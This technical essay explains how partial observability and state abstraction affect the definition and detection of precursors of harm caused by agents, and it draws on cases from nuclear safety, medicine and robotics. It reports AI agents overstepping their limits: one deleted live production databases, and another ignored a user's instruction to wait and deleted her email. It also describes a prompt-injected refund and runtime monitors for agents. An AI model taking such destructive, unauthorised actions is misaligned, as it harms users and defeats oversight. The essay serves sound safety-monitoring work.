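# Partial observability, state abstraction and the definition of precursors of agent harm

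## Agents, states and observations

A precursor of harm is a situation from which an agent is likely or certain to go on to cause harm. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a language model with access to a computer. Engineers look for precursors because a warning is most useful while someone can still intervene. To identify precursors, they must first define what counts as a situation. Researchers in control theory and artificial intelligence call it the state, but they use the word for several different things. Partial observability means that an agent's sensors do not capture the full state of its surroundings. State abstraction means deliberately describing many detailed states with fewer, coarser ones. Either can make a dangerous situation indistinguishable from a harmless one.

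### A delete command on two servers

Suppose a software agent, a language model that works by typing commands into a computer, is about to run a command that deletes a database. It may be on a test server, which holds disposable copies that can be deleted without harm, or on a production server, which holds the live data of paying customers. The screen looks the same on both. Of 1,000 runs that reach this screen, 900 are on test servers, and none of those ends in harm. The other 100 are on production servers, and 90 of those end in harm.

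| What the observer knows | Runs | Runs that end in harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen only | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| The screen, and that the server is a test server | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| The screen, and that the server is a production server | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Whether "about to run the command" is a precursor depends on whether the state is defined as the screen alone or the screen together with the server. An observer who sees only the screen will put the risk at 9%, which many operators would accept. An observer who also knows the server will put it at 0% in nine runs out of ten and 90% in the tenth. All three figures are correct given what the observer knows.

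Like the screen, "production server" groups together situations that can differ. Something must explain why ten of the production runs end without harm. Perhaps a permission setting blocked the command, or the tables were empty. A finer description might separate the production runs, 90% of which end in harm, into those that were certain to end badly and those that were certain not to.

Accidents roughly like this have already happened. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in a staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a block of cloud storage. The live database was tied to that storage, so the agent erased it too. (The cloud provider later said that it had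 restored the data.) In July another agent was repairing the database of a personal project. It ran a migration command, a routine tool for changing the structure of a database, and gave the production address where the tool expected a disposable "shadow" database. This deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Writing for the company that makes the tool, Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, so whether the command is harmful depends on the address it is given.

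### Policies, trajectories and harm

The world state sₜ is a full specification of the agent's environment at step t (and of the agent, where needed), detailed enough to fix the probabilities of what follows. The agent takes an action aₜ and the world moves to sₜ₊₁. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π, which in general gives each available action a probability. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states, observations and actions in one run.

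Harm needs a definition of the same kind. A common device is to list the bad world states in a set, B, and to say that the harm event occurs when the trajectory enters B. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, do this under the name AVOID. For the delete command, B contains every world state in which customers' live data is gone. The horizon, k, is the number of steps ahead that count. Risk is then the probability of harm within the horizon:

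riskₖ(s) = Pr( sₜ₊ᵢ ∈ B for some i from 1 to k | sₜ = s, π )

The horizon and the policy can each greatly change the risk from a given state. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a robot on a grid with a slippery floor. When the robot tries to move one square, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and slides two squares with probability 0.2. An obstacle stands in column 5 of the robot's row. If the robot keeps heading east from column 2, it cannot hit the obstacle on the next step, but its risk of doing so within two steps is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. From column 3, the risk is 0.2 on the next step and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 within two. If the robot turns south instead, the next step carries no risk from either square.

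The robot's sensors are noisy, and after its first move it cannot tell which of the two columns it is in. The question "How risky is it to go east from here?" therefore has two answers, even when everyone agrees on the obstacle, the policy and the horizon. We must also choose a criterion, such as a threshold on risk, to determine which answer, if either, makes the robot's position a precursor.

### The Markov property

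The phrase "enough to fix the probabilities of what follows" has an exact form, the Markov property:

Pr( sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ ) = Pr( sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ )

In words: for anyone who has the present state and action, the earlier ones add nothing to the forecast.

The agent's screen fails this test. Suppose the agent printed the machine's name twenty steps ago and the line has since scrolled away. A person who reads the log back that far can predict the outcome of the delete command better than a person who reads only the present screen. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) mentions the usual repair, which is to include the last few steps in the state. Here the window would have to reach back to the printed name, so ten steps would be too few. A longer window would not help if the name never appeared.

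A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of an agent in a world whose states have the Markov property. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for that action in that state. The agent always observes which state it is in, though it may be very uncertain about what its actions will do.

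Reward affects risk only by shaping the policy that an agent learns. Once the policy is fixed, T, π and B determine the risk from any world state. If the policy uses the agent's memory, s has to include that memory for riskₖ(s) to have a single value. For example, an agent that remembers reading "production" twenty steps ago may hold back on a server where an agent without that memory would go ahead.

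### What the agent sees

The partially observable version, the POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and an observation function. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after the agent takes action a and reaches state s′. Carr and colleagues let the observation depend only on the state, which is just as general because a modeller can always include the last action in the state.

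An observation function can obscure the world state in two ways. First, one state may produce several observations. The office robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' opening example sometimes sees a corridor as a corner. Second, two states may produce the same observation, which is called aliasing. This happens with the delete command, where O assigns the same screen to both servers with probability 1. In an example from Carr and colleagues, switching on a light is safe in most situations but not during a gas leak, and an agent with no sense of smell observes the same dark room in both cases.

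An agent that reacts only to its latest observation has to treat all places that look alike in the same way. It can do better by using its history, the sequence of observations and actions up to now:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In *Missingness-MDPs*, Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) call the history the "observable fragment" of a trajectory, which is what remains after deleting the world states. In general, the last observation alone is not a Markovian signal, so the agent needs the whole history to act as well as it can (*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, 2019). A policy in a POMDP is therefore a rule from histories to action probabilities.

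Histories are awkward to use as states, however. They grow at every step, and a long one may never recur, so nobody can estimate its risk by counting how often it ended in harm. Agents and their overseers therefore work with shorter summaries of the history.

### Descriptions and cells

A description is any rule that assigns to each situation the thing to be called its state. Four descriptions recur in work on agents:

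- The observation is what the sensors deliver at the present step.
- The belief is the probability distribution over world states, given everything observed and done so far.
- The latent is the internal vector by which a trained network represents its input.
- Chosen features are a few quantities that a designer has picked, such as whether a command contains the word "delete".

Here φ is a description, and φ(s) is the value it assigns to the world state s. A cell is the set of all world states with the same value of φ(s). The screen puts the test server and the production server in one cell. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four squares are in a row, and the third is the goal and looks different from the rest. The observation therefore has two cells, {1, 2, 4} and {3}. Abel studies the case in which φ is a state abstraction, a chosen many-to-one map. He gives the example of a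 hiker who reduces a forest to six places on the way back to camp, leaving out the weather and the hiker's exact orientation. He adds that six states would be entirely insufficient for some problems.

Beliefs and latents depend on the agent's history as well as its present surroundings. Two agents on the same production server can hold different beliefs about it if only one has seen the machine's name. The definition of a cell still works if the world state includes the agent's log and memory, because each of the four descriptions is then a function of the world state, apart from any randomness in the agent's processing.

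The risk figure for a cell is the average risk of its members, weighted by how often each occurs. In the delete example, the 9% is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 90%. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 come from the record of runs, and inspecting either server or the screen would not reveal them. Abel's construction of a coarse MDP from a detailed one also requires weights that sum to 1 within each cell, in addition to the detailed model and φ.

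Whether a description is good enough depends on what someone wants to learn from it. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) defines a summary of histories as sufficient for a quantity f, which describes a history under a given policy, if f can always be worked out from the summary alone. A summary is therefore sufficient for risk when no two histories that it merges differ in risk. The screen is useless for telling a harmless run from a disastrous one, even if it is sufficient for predicting whether the delete command will finish without an error message.

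### Missing from the start, or lost on the way

Sensors turn the state of the world into observations, and a later step turns the history of observations into a description that someone uses as the state in a calculation. Either step can remove distinctions that were present in its input.

Two world states that have produced the same history will produce the same belief, and the same latent or list of features computed from that history. Later processing cannot separate them without a new observation. An agent that doesn't know which server it is on might, for instance, run a command that prints the machine's name. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. Their robot may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. Similarly,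 the agent might learn which server it was on by running a delete command.

Wendland and colleagues model this first kind of loss on its own. In their models, each feature of the world state arrives either intact or as a blank, as when a loosely attached thermometer leaves a gap in a patient's chart. Blanks are sometimes informative, because the chance of a blank can depend on the missing value, a case statisticians call "missing not at random". For example, if production servers hid their names for security and test servers displayed theirs, a missing name at the prompt would be a reason for caution.

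At the second stage, information is lost after it has reached the agent. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes on his weblog an account by Summer Yue, who had asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the automatic shortening of an agent's history when it outgrows the model's input. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began clearing out her mail. A summary that kept the instruction might have prevented this, but an extra sensor would not have.

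In real accidents it can be hard to tell which stage failed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that when the PocketOS agent's user asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had acted without understanding how storage volumes behave across environments. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the decisive fact had never entered the history and the agent did not look for it. The July case was probably a failure at the second stage. The agent supplied the production address, so its command already contained the fact that distinguished a live database from a disposable one, unless a variable name stood in for the address.

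## What makes a state a precursor

The delete command carries a 90% risk on a production server, but calling that state a precursor also requires a threshold for the risk or a baseline to compare it with. Researchers use four main criteria, which can classify the same state differently.

| Criterion | A state s is a precursor if | What the answer depends on besides s |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | riskₖ(s) is at least a threshold p | The policy, the horizon k and p |
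| Raised risk | riskₖ(s) exceeds the risk in a comparison case | The policy, k and the comparison case |
| Point of no return | Harm eventually follows with probability 1 under every policy | The actions available |
| Causal condition | Changing one part of s, with all else fixed, changes riskₖ(s) | The policy, k, the part changed and its replacement |

### High risk

Monitors commonly use the first criterion. In *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) call a partial run "p-critical" if the probability of the bad event, given that run, is at least p. In their example, an alarm sounds and a human takes over once a drone's flight becomes p-critical for a crash. The alarm could sound before take-off if p were below the drone's overall chance of crashing, and might sound too late if p were close to 1. They add that p should typically be lower when the event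 is worse.

Because risk depends on the policy, changing the policy can change whether a state is a precursor. Suppose the agent shows the delete command to its user before sending it, and the user rejects it half the time. The risk on the production server falls from 90% to 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the state is no longer a precursor, although the server and the command are the same.

When nobody knows the policy, a cautious monitor can calculate risk under the worst one. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an aircraft coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. Each state has a risk, such as the probability of a crash within H steps. The monitor calculates the risk for every way the vehicle could behave, given the sensor readings so far, and compares the highest with the alarm threshold. A rule like this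 would flag every production server where an agent can delete data, even if the agent never does.

### Raised risk

The nuclear industry uses both high risk and raised risk to identify precursors. In 1978 a review group recommended that analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to study "potentially significant sequences and precursors" at American reactors. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and released the programme's first major report in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Analysts enter a real event into a computer model of the plant and calculate how likely it was to damage the reactor core.

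The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. The first is for events that disturb the plant, such as a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power. Analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given the event and any equipment failures that came with it. The event is normally a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, it was 39%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Most precursors are far milder. An event at the threshold would almost never lead to core damage, and a threshold that low makes sense only because core damage is so grave.

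The second calculation is for equipment that was broken or out of service when no such disturbance occurred. Analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted, compared with the same plant with the equipment working. The threshold is again one in a million, so whether a fault is a precursor can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose (with invented figures) that a failed pump raises the chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 per year to 5 in 100,000. Over three months, the increase is 0.00004 × ¼ = 0.00001, ten times the threshold. Over one week, it is about 0.0000008, which is below the threshold.

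The comparison case can also vary between plants. For each plant, the Commission calculates the probability of core damage after an unrecoverable loss of feedwater and after an unrecoverable loss of the condenser, both of which help to remove heat. If the larger probability is above one in a million, it becomes the threshold for disturbances at that plant. Since 1988 this rule has excluded routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment works.

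*Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, by Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), defines raised risk in general as Pr(effect | cause) > Pr(effect). The inequality must hold under every policy that ever reaches the cause. In one of the paper's models, it holds for every policy that reaches the cause and reacts only to the present state, but fails for a policy that acts differently on its second visit to a state.

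They also distinguish a strict version, in which every state in a set must raise the probability of the effect, from a global version, in which only the set as a whole must do so. In their example, the effect has an overall probability of 1/2. It is certain from one state and has probability 1/4 from another, and runs are equally likely to reach either. The average for the pair is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 5/8, which is above 1/2, so the pair passes the global test even though the second state lowers the probability. The strict version is better for deciding which states to avoid. They recommend the global version for monitors that cannot distinguish the states.

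We can also compare a state's risk with that of the preceding state. This picks out the moments when the danger increased, rather than all the moments when it was high. If an agent was bound to try the delete command once it connected to the production server, its risk jumped when it connected and stayed at 90% until it sent the command.

### Points of no return

A point of no return is a state from which no available course of action avoids harm. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, call it a dead-end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from earlier work by Fatemi on how agents explore and applies it to hospital patients.

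Harm can be certain long before it happens. In an example grid world from Fatemi and colleagues, an agent may wander among dead-end squares for a random number of steps before it reaches the "death gate". A monitor that predicts only three steps ahead could therefore estimate zero risk in a state where harm is inevitable. The software equivalent would be an irrevocable instruction to wipe a disk in thirty days.

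To find dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues give a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting later rewards. The expected total reward is then minus the probability of a bad outcome. The best policy minimizes that probability, so an action's value under this policy is minus the lowest probability of a bad outcome that later decisions can achieve. A state is a dead-end exactly when this value is −1 for every action.

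They estimated these values from the intensive-care records of 19,611 patients with sepsis. Individual measurements gave only a partial picture of a patient's condition, so they used a neural network to build the states from sequences of 44 measurements and the last treatment given. A threshold of −1 was impractical because of estimation errors, so they raised a red flag at a median value of −0.25 across 25 possible treatments. The flag marks high estimated risk, and they warn against reading it as proof of a dead-end. The records cannot prove a dead-end because they do not show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody tried.

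Robotics engineers approach the same problem by identifying safe states. A safety filter is a program that checks a robot's intended action and overrides it if necessary. Ideally the filter would use the viability kernel, which is the set of all states from which the robot can be kept safe. Finding this set requires too much computation for many robots, so engineers choose one backup manoeuvre and check whether it would keep the robot safe.

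Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the recoverable set as the states from which a given policy keeps the robot within a safe set C throughout a horizon T and brings it into a terminal set S₀ at time T. S₀ is a region where the robot can remain safely. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a ground vehicle may do this by standing still, a fixed-wing aircraft by circling, and a spacecraft by entering a safe orbit.

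An agent in a state that is not recoverable in this sense may still be able to avoid harm. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car is outside the recoverable set for braking, although it might still steer around the wall. If the horizon T is only 3 seconds, the car is outside the set even on an empty road, because it cannot stop within that time. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter of this kind may override a controller that would have stayed safe by other means.

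In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use recoverability to label training data. An action counts as a hazard if the backup policy cannot recover from the state that follows. They compute these labels from the true state, but the filter receives only a latent representation. An agent that cannot observe the state has fewer usable policies, so it may be unable to prevent a harm that a better-informed agent could avoid.

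### Causal conditions

A state can be associated with higher risk without contributing to harm. Suppose that half of the 1,000 runs in the delete example happen during office hours, including 90 of the 100 production runs. If 90% of production runs end in harm and no test runs do, the risk during office hours is 81/500, or about 16%, compared with 9% overall. But moving a test run from midnight to noon would not make it harmful. Finding out what contributes to harm requires changing one thing and running the agent again.

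*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests how a step in a language-model agent's run affects the outcome. In its example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah's software keeps the steps before a chosen point, has the same model choose the next step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the outcome is bad with what happened in the original run.

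Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant first step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the *last* step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference, which he calls the point of commitment. In the refund example, this is the decision, one step before the refund. Redrawing later steps under the same policy no longer prevents the refund, but a supervisor might still be able to block the payment, so a point of commitment can come before the point of no return. Shah checked the method against artificial models with known causes, and his demonstrations use simulated tools.

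Causes can also overlap. Suppose harm requires two errors, each with a probability of 0.3, and both occur. Redrawing the second error reduces the probability of harm from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the first error also redraws the second, which reduces the probability of harm to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. These effects add up to 1.61, so they can't be shares of responsibility for a single harm. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over the different combinations of steps held fixed. On a synthetic model with two such errors, this method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45.

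*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a test that replaces one step of a failed run with a different step and reruns the later steps to see whether the task now succeeds. The result also depends on which replacement is used. Replacing the delete command with one that lists the tables would prevent the harm, but replacing it with one that deletes the tables one at a time would not.

Keeping "all else fixed" is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a software benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored copies of each state and ran the same fixed script from each copy, without a language model. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The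 saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring this position as well eliminated the divergences.

This omission matters for claims about what would have happened in one particular run, because they require the original random draws. Estimating the probability of harm requires many reruns, but any suitable draws will do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish changing what an agent reads from changing the world. If an agent is running on a production server, editing its log to read "test" would show how the log affects its behaviour, but the customers' data would still be at stake.

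Interrupting an agent changes what it does next, sometimes for the worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail its task. The model distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when its warnings were used to make the agent retry a step or to add a caution to the agent's input, one agent's success rate on a set of questions fell by about 26 percentage points, even under the least damaging setting.

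An intervention can derail a run that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening then changes the success rate by p × r − (1 − p) × d. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%, which implies a rise of about 5 percentage points. If p were 50% and r and d stayed the same, the success rate would fall by 22 points. An accurate estimate of high risk is therefore not enough to show that a particular intervention will help.

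### Before and after the delete command

To apply the criteria to the production server, suppose that the agent always sends the command, that a permission setting blocks it in the ten harmless production runs, and that nobody can cancel it after the server accepts it. Harm is still the loss of customers' live data, and the horizon is long enough for the deletion to finish.

| Criterion | Just before the agent sends the command | Just after the server accepts it |
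|---|---|---|
| High risk, with a threshold of 50% | Yes: 90% | Yes: 100% |
| Raised risk, compared with the average of all 1,000 runs | Yes: 90% against 9% | Yes: 100% against 9% |
| Raised risk, compared with the preceding state | No: it was already 90% | Yes: up from 90% |
| Point of no return | No: the agent could stop | Yes |
| Causal condition: make the agent stop | Yes: from 90% to 0% | No: 100% either way |
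| Causal condition: swap in a test server | Yes: from 90% to 0% | Yes: from 100% to 0% |

The moment before the command is more useful to someone who wants to intervene, even though the risk is higher afterwards. An investigator explaining the loss would also want to know about the server, which still affects the outcome when the agent's choices no longer do. On a test server the risk is 0% at both moments, so the first three criteria do not apply. The causal condition still applies in a sense, because replacing the test server with a production server would raise the risk. People looking for precursors need to specify conditions that increase risk, or they will also find the safeguards.

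*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three moments in recorded runs of language-model agents. The "signal" is the first step at which the risk is visible in the record, the "boundary" is the step that violates the agent's rules, and the "last preventable step" is the last one at which intervention still prevents harm. Suppose the log shows the word "production" at step 5, the agent breaks its rules by sending a delete command at step 25, and the server allows cancellation until step 28. The signal is then step 5, the boundary is step 25, and the last preventable step is step 28. The point of no return comes after step 28.

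Gu and colleagues train their monitor to let the agent continue before the signal, prefer asking for clarification between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent by the last preventable step. A language model placed these landmarks in the training data, so they are judgements about when intervention would have worked rather than results of actual interventions.

### Choosing the states and the harm

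All of these calculations begin with a set of states that someone has chosen. At a nuclear plant, the risk model determines which failures and sequences can affect the result, and analysts sometimes extend it to cover fires, floods or earthquakes. In the sepsis study, a neural network constructed the states. Shah defines the state as exactly the information the agent uses to decide: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and its full message history. If those are identical on the test and production servers, the two situations are the same state in his model, so "swap in a test server" does not change the state.

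Defining harm is also a choice, because the definition groups many different outcomes under one label. The nuclear programme counts damage to the core as harm, whether or not anyone is hurt. Fatemi and colleagues define "death" as the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive. That point may come hours or days before biological death, for instance when a patient asks for treatment to stop.

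*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. An incident leads to at least one of several listed harms, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The definition of a hazard resembles the high-risk criterion but doesn't specify a threshold, horizon or policy, so two investigators who accept it could still disagree about whether an event with a 9% chance of causing the loss of a database is a hazard.

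In the delete example, suppose harm means that the data is lost *permanently*, and that backups restore it in 80 of the 90 damaging runs. The risk on a production server just before the agent sends the command is then 10% instead of 90%. That state is no longer high risk at a threshold of 50%, but its risk is still raised, because the average over all 1,000 runs has fallen to 1%. The point of no return also moves. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) lists rollback, which restores an earlier state, among the ways an agent can continue after a failure. If a working backup exists, the accepted command is not a point of no return for permanent loss. It is still one for an interruption in service if customers cannot use the database during the restore.

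## How aliasing and grouping hide precursors

A monitor usually has a risk figure for a cell rather than for a single world state. That figure is an average, so it can be far below the alarm threshold even when some states in the cell have a risk far above the threshold. In a mixed cell, which contains both safe and dangerous world states, the dangerous states are precursors that the description hides.

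### One operation with two causes

The description φ can put two different world states in one cell because the sensors cannot detect the difference or because a designer leaves it out of the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* describes a robot that can see only forward, although whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. A designer would create the same problem by fitting a rear camera but leaving its picture out of the state.

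*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) uses this equivalence. It starts with a world whose state the agent observes exactly, rounds each state to one of a limited set of values, and treats the result as a POMDP with the rounded values as observations. These values generally lack the Markov property, because earlier ones can carry information about what comes next that the current one doesn't.

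The term "perceptual aliasing" comes from Whitehead and Ballard's *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). Their simulated robot stacks coloured blocks. It can mark two objects at a time, and it receives 20 bits of information about them and the scene. Two different piles produce identical bits if the robot marks similar parts of each. The aliasing therefore depends both on the designers, who fixed the number of markers, and on the robot, which decides where to put them. Whitehead and Ballard note that aliasing also occurs inside a decision program when one of its rules matches several world states. They call aliasing "a blessing or a curse", and it is a blessing when φ discards only details that don't matter for the task.

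The remedy for aliasing depends on its cause. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes a program that selects visual features one at a time. Aliasing is unavoidable when the program has selected only a few features, but it can remove the aliasing by selecting more. Selecting more features would not help the robot with no rear camera, which has to turn round to see behind it.

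### Averages that move with the mix

As a formula, the average risk for a cell c is:

riskₖ(c) = Σ w(s) × riskₖ(s), summed over the states s in c

Here w(s) is the share of visits to the cell made when the world state is s. For the delete-command screen, the result is the 9% given earlier.

Suppose a monitor sees only the screen and raises an alarm when risk exceeds 20%. It never raises one, and all 90 harmful runs go ahead. Lowering the threshold to 5% would trigger the alarm in all 1,000 runs, 910 of which would have ended without harm. No threshold separates the servers, because the monitor assigns both the same risk.

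That number changes with the mix of runs, even if nothing changes on either server:

| Test runs | Production runs | Harmful runs | Risk at the screen | Alarm at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 90 | 0.9% | Never |
| 900 | 100 | 90 | 9% | Never |
| 300 | 100 | 90 | 22.5% | Always |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 45% | Always |

Running more tests makes the screen look safer without protecting any customers. For the same reason, a risk figure from a trial in which nearly all the servers were disposable is a poor guide to what will happen once the agent is in use.

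An agent's own learning can also shift the mix. In an example from Whitehead and Ballard, an agent walks along a row of eight squares to a reward at the far end. The third and sixth squares look the same to it, so it learns one value for both, between the third's low value and the sixth's high one. When it reaches the fourth square, stepping back to the third seems attractive because the third looks like the sixth, which is close to the goal. The agent starts turning back and so visits the sixth square less often. The shared value then falls, going forward looks better again, and the cycle repeats. Operators could fall into a similar cycle with the delete screen. If they responded to the 22.5% alarm by moving production work to another tool, the alarm would stop, and they might take that as a reason to move the work back.

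We cannot tell from outcomes alone that a cell is mixed. We would also expect 90 losses in 1,000 runs if every run carried a 9% risk. The variance of the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none) is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819 in both cases. In the mixed case, the difference between the servers accounts for 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.0729 of this, or 89%, but we can calculate that share only if we know which server each run was on.

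### A stove and a clock

Grouping can also hide how much time is left. Suppose a household robot leaves a lit stove to do another job and returns in each minute with probability 0.2. The harm event occurs if it stays away for ten minutes with the stove on, which violates a safety rule. With m minutes left, the robot violates the rule only if it fails to return m times in a row, so the risk is 0.8ᵐ. This is 0.107 when the robot leaves and 0.8 when one minute remains.

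Now suppose an engineer describes the whole absence as one state, "away, stove on", and fits a Markov chain to pooled counts. In 10,000 absences the robot spends about 44,631 minutes away. About 8,926 absences end with its return and 1,074 with a violation. A minute in this state therefore leads to a return with probability 8,926 / 44,631 = 0.2, to a violation with probability 1,074 / 44,631 = 0.024, and otherwise to another minute away. The probability that a violation comes before a return is then

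0.024 / (0.024 + 0.2) = 0.107

The chain gives this figure at every minute, because it has no record of how long the robot has been gone.

| Minutes left | Risk with a clock in the state | Risk from the one-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.107 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the one-state monitor raises no alarm for any of the 1,074 violations. With a clock in the state, the alarm sounds when five minutes are left. About 3,277 of the 10,000 absences last that long, so roughly two in three alarms are false, but the alarm sounds five minutes before every violation.

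The monitor doesn't need all ten readings of the clock. If the engineer divides the absence into its first five minutes and its last five, the average risk is 0.160 in the first block and 0.487 in the second. These estimates are cruder, but the alarm sounds at the same moment as before because the boundary between the blocks falls where the risk crosses the threshold.

The engineer could also estimate the risk of "away, stove on" as the fraction of the robot's minutes in that state that belonged to absences ending in a violation. Each violation contributes ten such minutes, so the estimate is 10,740 / 44,631 = 0.241. This is also below the threshold, but more than twice the chain's figure.

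The gap arises because the state doesn't include a clock. The chain's estimate of a state's risk is based on the state that follows it, as in temporal-difference learning, whereas the count is based on how each run ended, as in Monte Carlo estimation. If the state had the Markov property, the two would agree given enough data. A parameter called λ adjusts an estimate between these two methods, and *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes measuring partial observability by the difference between the estimates at two values of λ. In a maze experiment, the difference was zero when the agent could observe everything and grew as the researchers added aliasing.

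This measure can reveal a mixed cell only if a longer memory would help undo the mixing. If nothing before the delete screen distinguishes the two servers, both methods give 9% and the gap is zero.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) illustrates the memory problem with five states. From the first state, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. When a description merges 2a and 2b, taking action a from the merged state leads to state 3 if the earlier action was a, and to state 4 if it was b. No single transition probability is right for the merged state, because the probability of reaching state 3 is either 1 or 0, depending on the earlier action. An engineer can still build a coarse model by choosing weights for 2a and 2b, but each choice gives a different model.

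### When grouping is harmless

Grouping hides no precursor if all the states in each cell have the same risk, because the cell's average risk then stays the same however its states are weighted. But states that have the same risk under one policy and horizon may have different risks under another. Suppose one command has a 50% chance of destroying the data immediately, and another schedules a job that has a 50% chance of destroying it one step later. Both commands carry a 50% risk over two steps, but over one step the second carries none.

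A stronger condition covers every horizon. In their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell call a chain lumpable if, for any two cells A and C, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into C:

Pr( sₜ₊₁ ∈ C | sₜ = s ) = Pr( sₜ₊₁ ∈ C | sₜ = s′ ) for all s and s′ in A

The cells then form a Markov chain, whatever the mix of states at the start. Suppose also that no cell contains both bad states and others. All the states in A then have the same chance of entering a bad cell on the next step, so their one-step risks are equal. Their two-step risks are equal too, because they depend only on the chance of entering each cell, which is the same for all states in A, and on that cell's one-step risk. The same argument applies to any number of steps.

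The state "away, stove on" fails the test because the chance of moving straight to a violation is 0.8 when one minute is left and zero before that. An engineer could safely merge states that differ only in which burner is lit, if the choice of burner affects neither the robot's return nor the rule.

Lumpability applies once the policy is fixed, and bisimulation extends the idea to an agent that can still choose its actions. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) defines two states as bisimilar if each action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. For example, a robot that washes dishes needs to distinguish kitchens by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but it can ignore the wallpaper.

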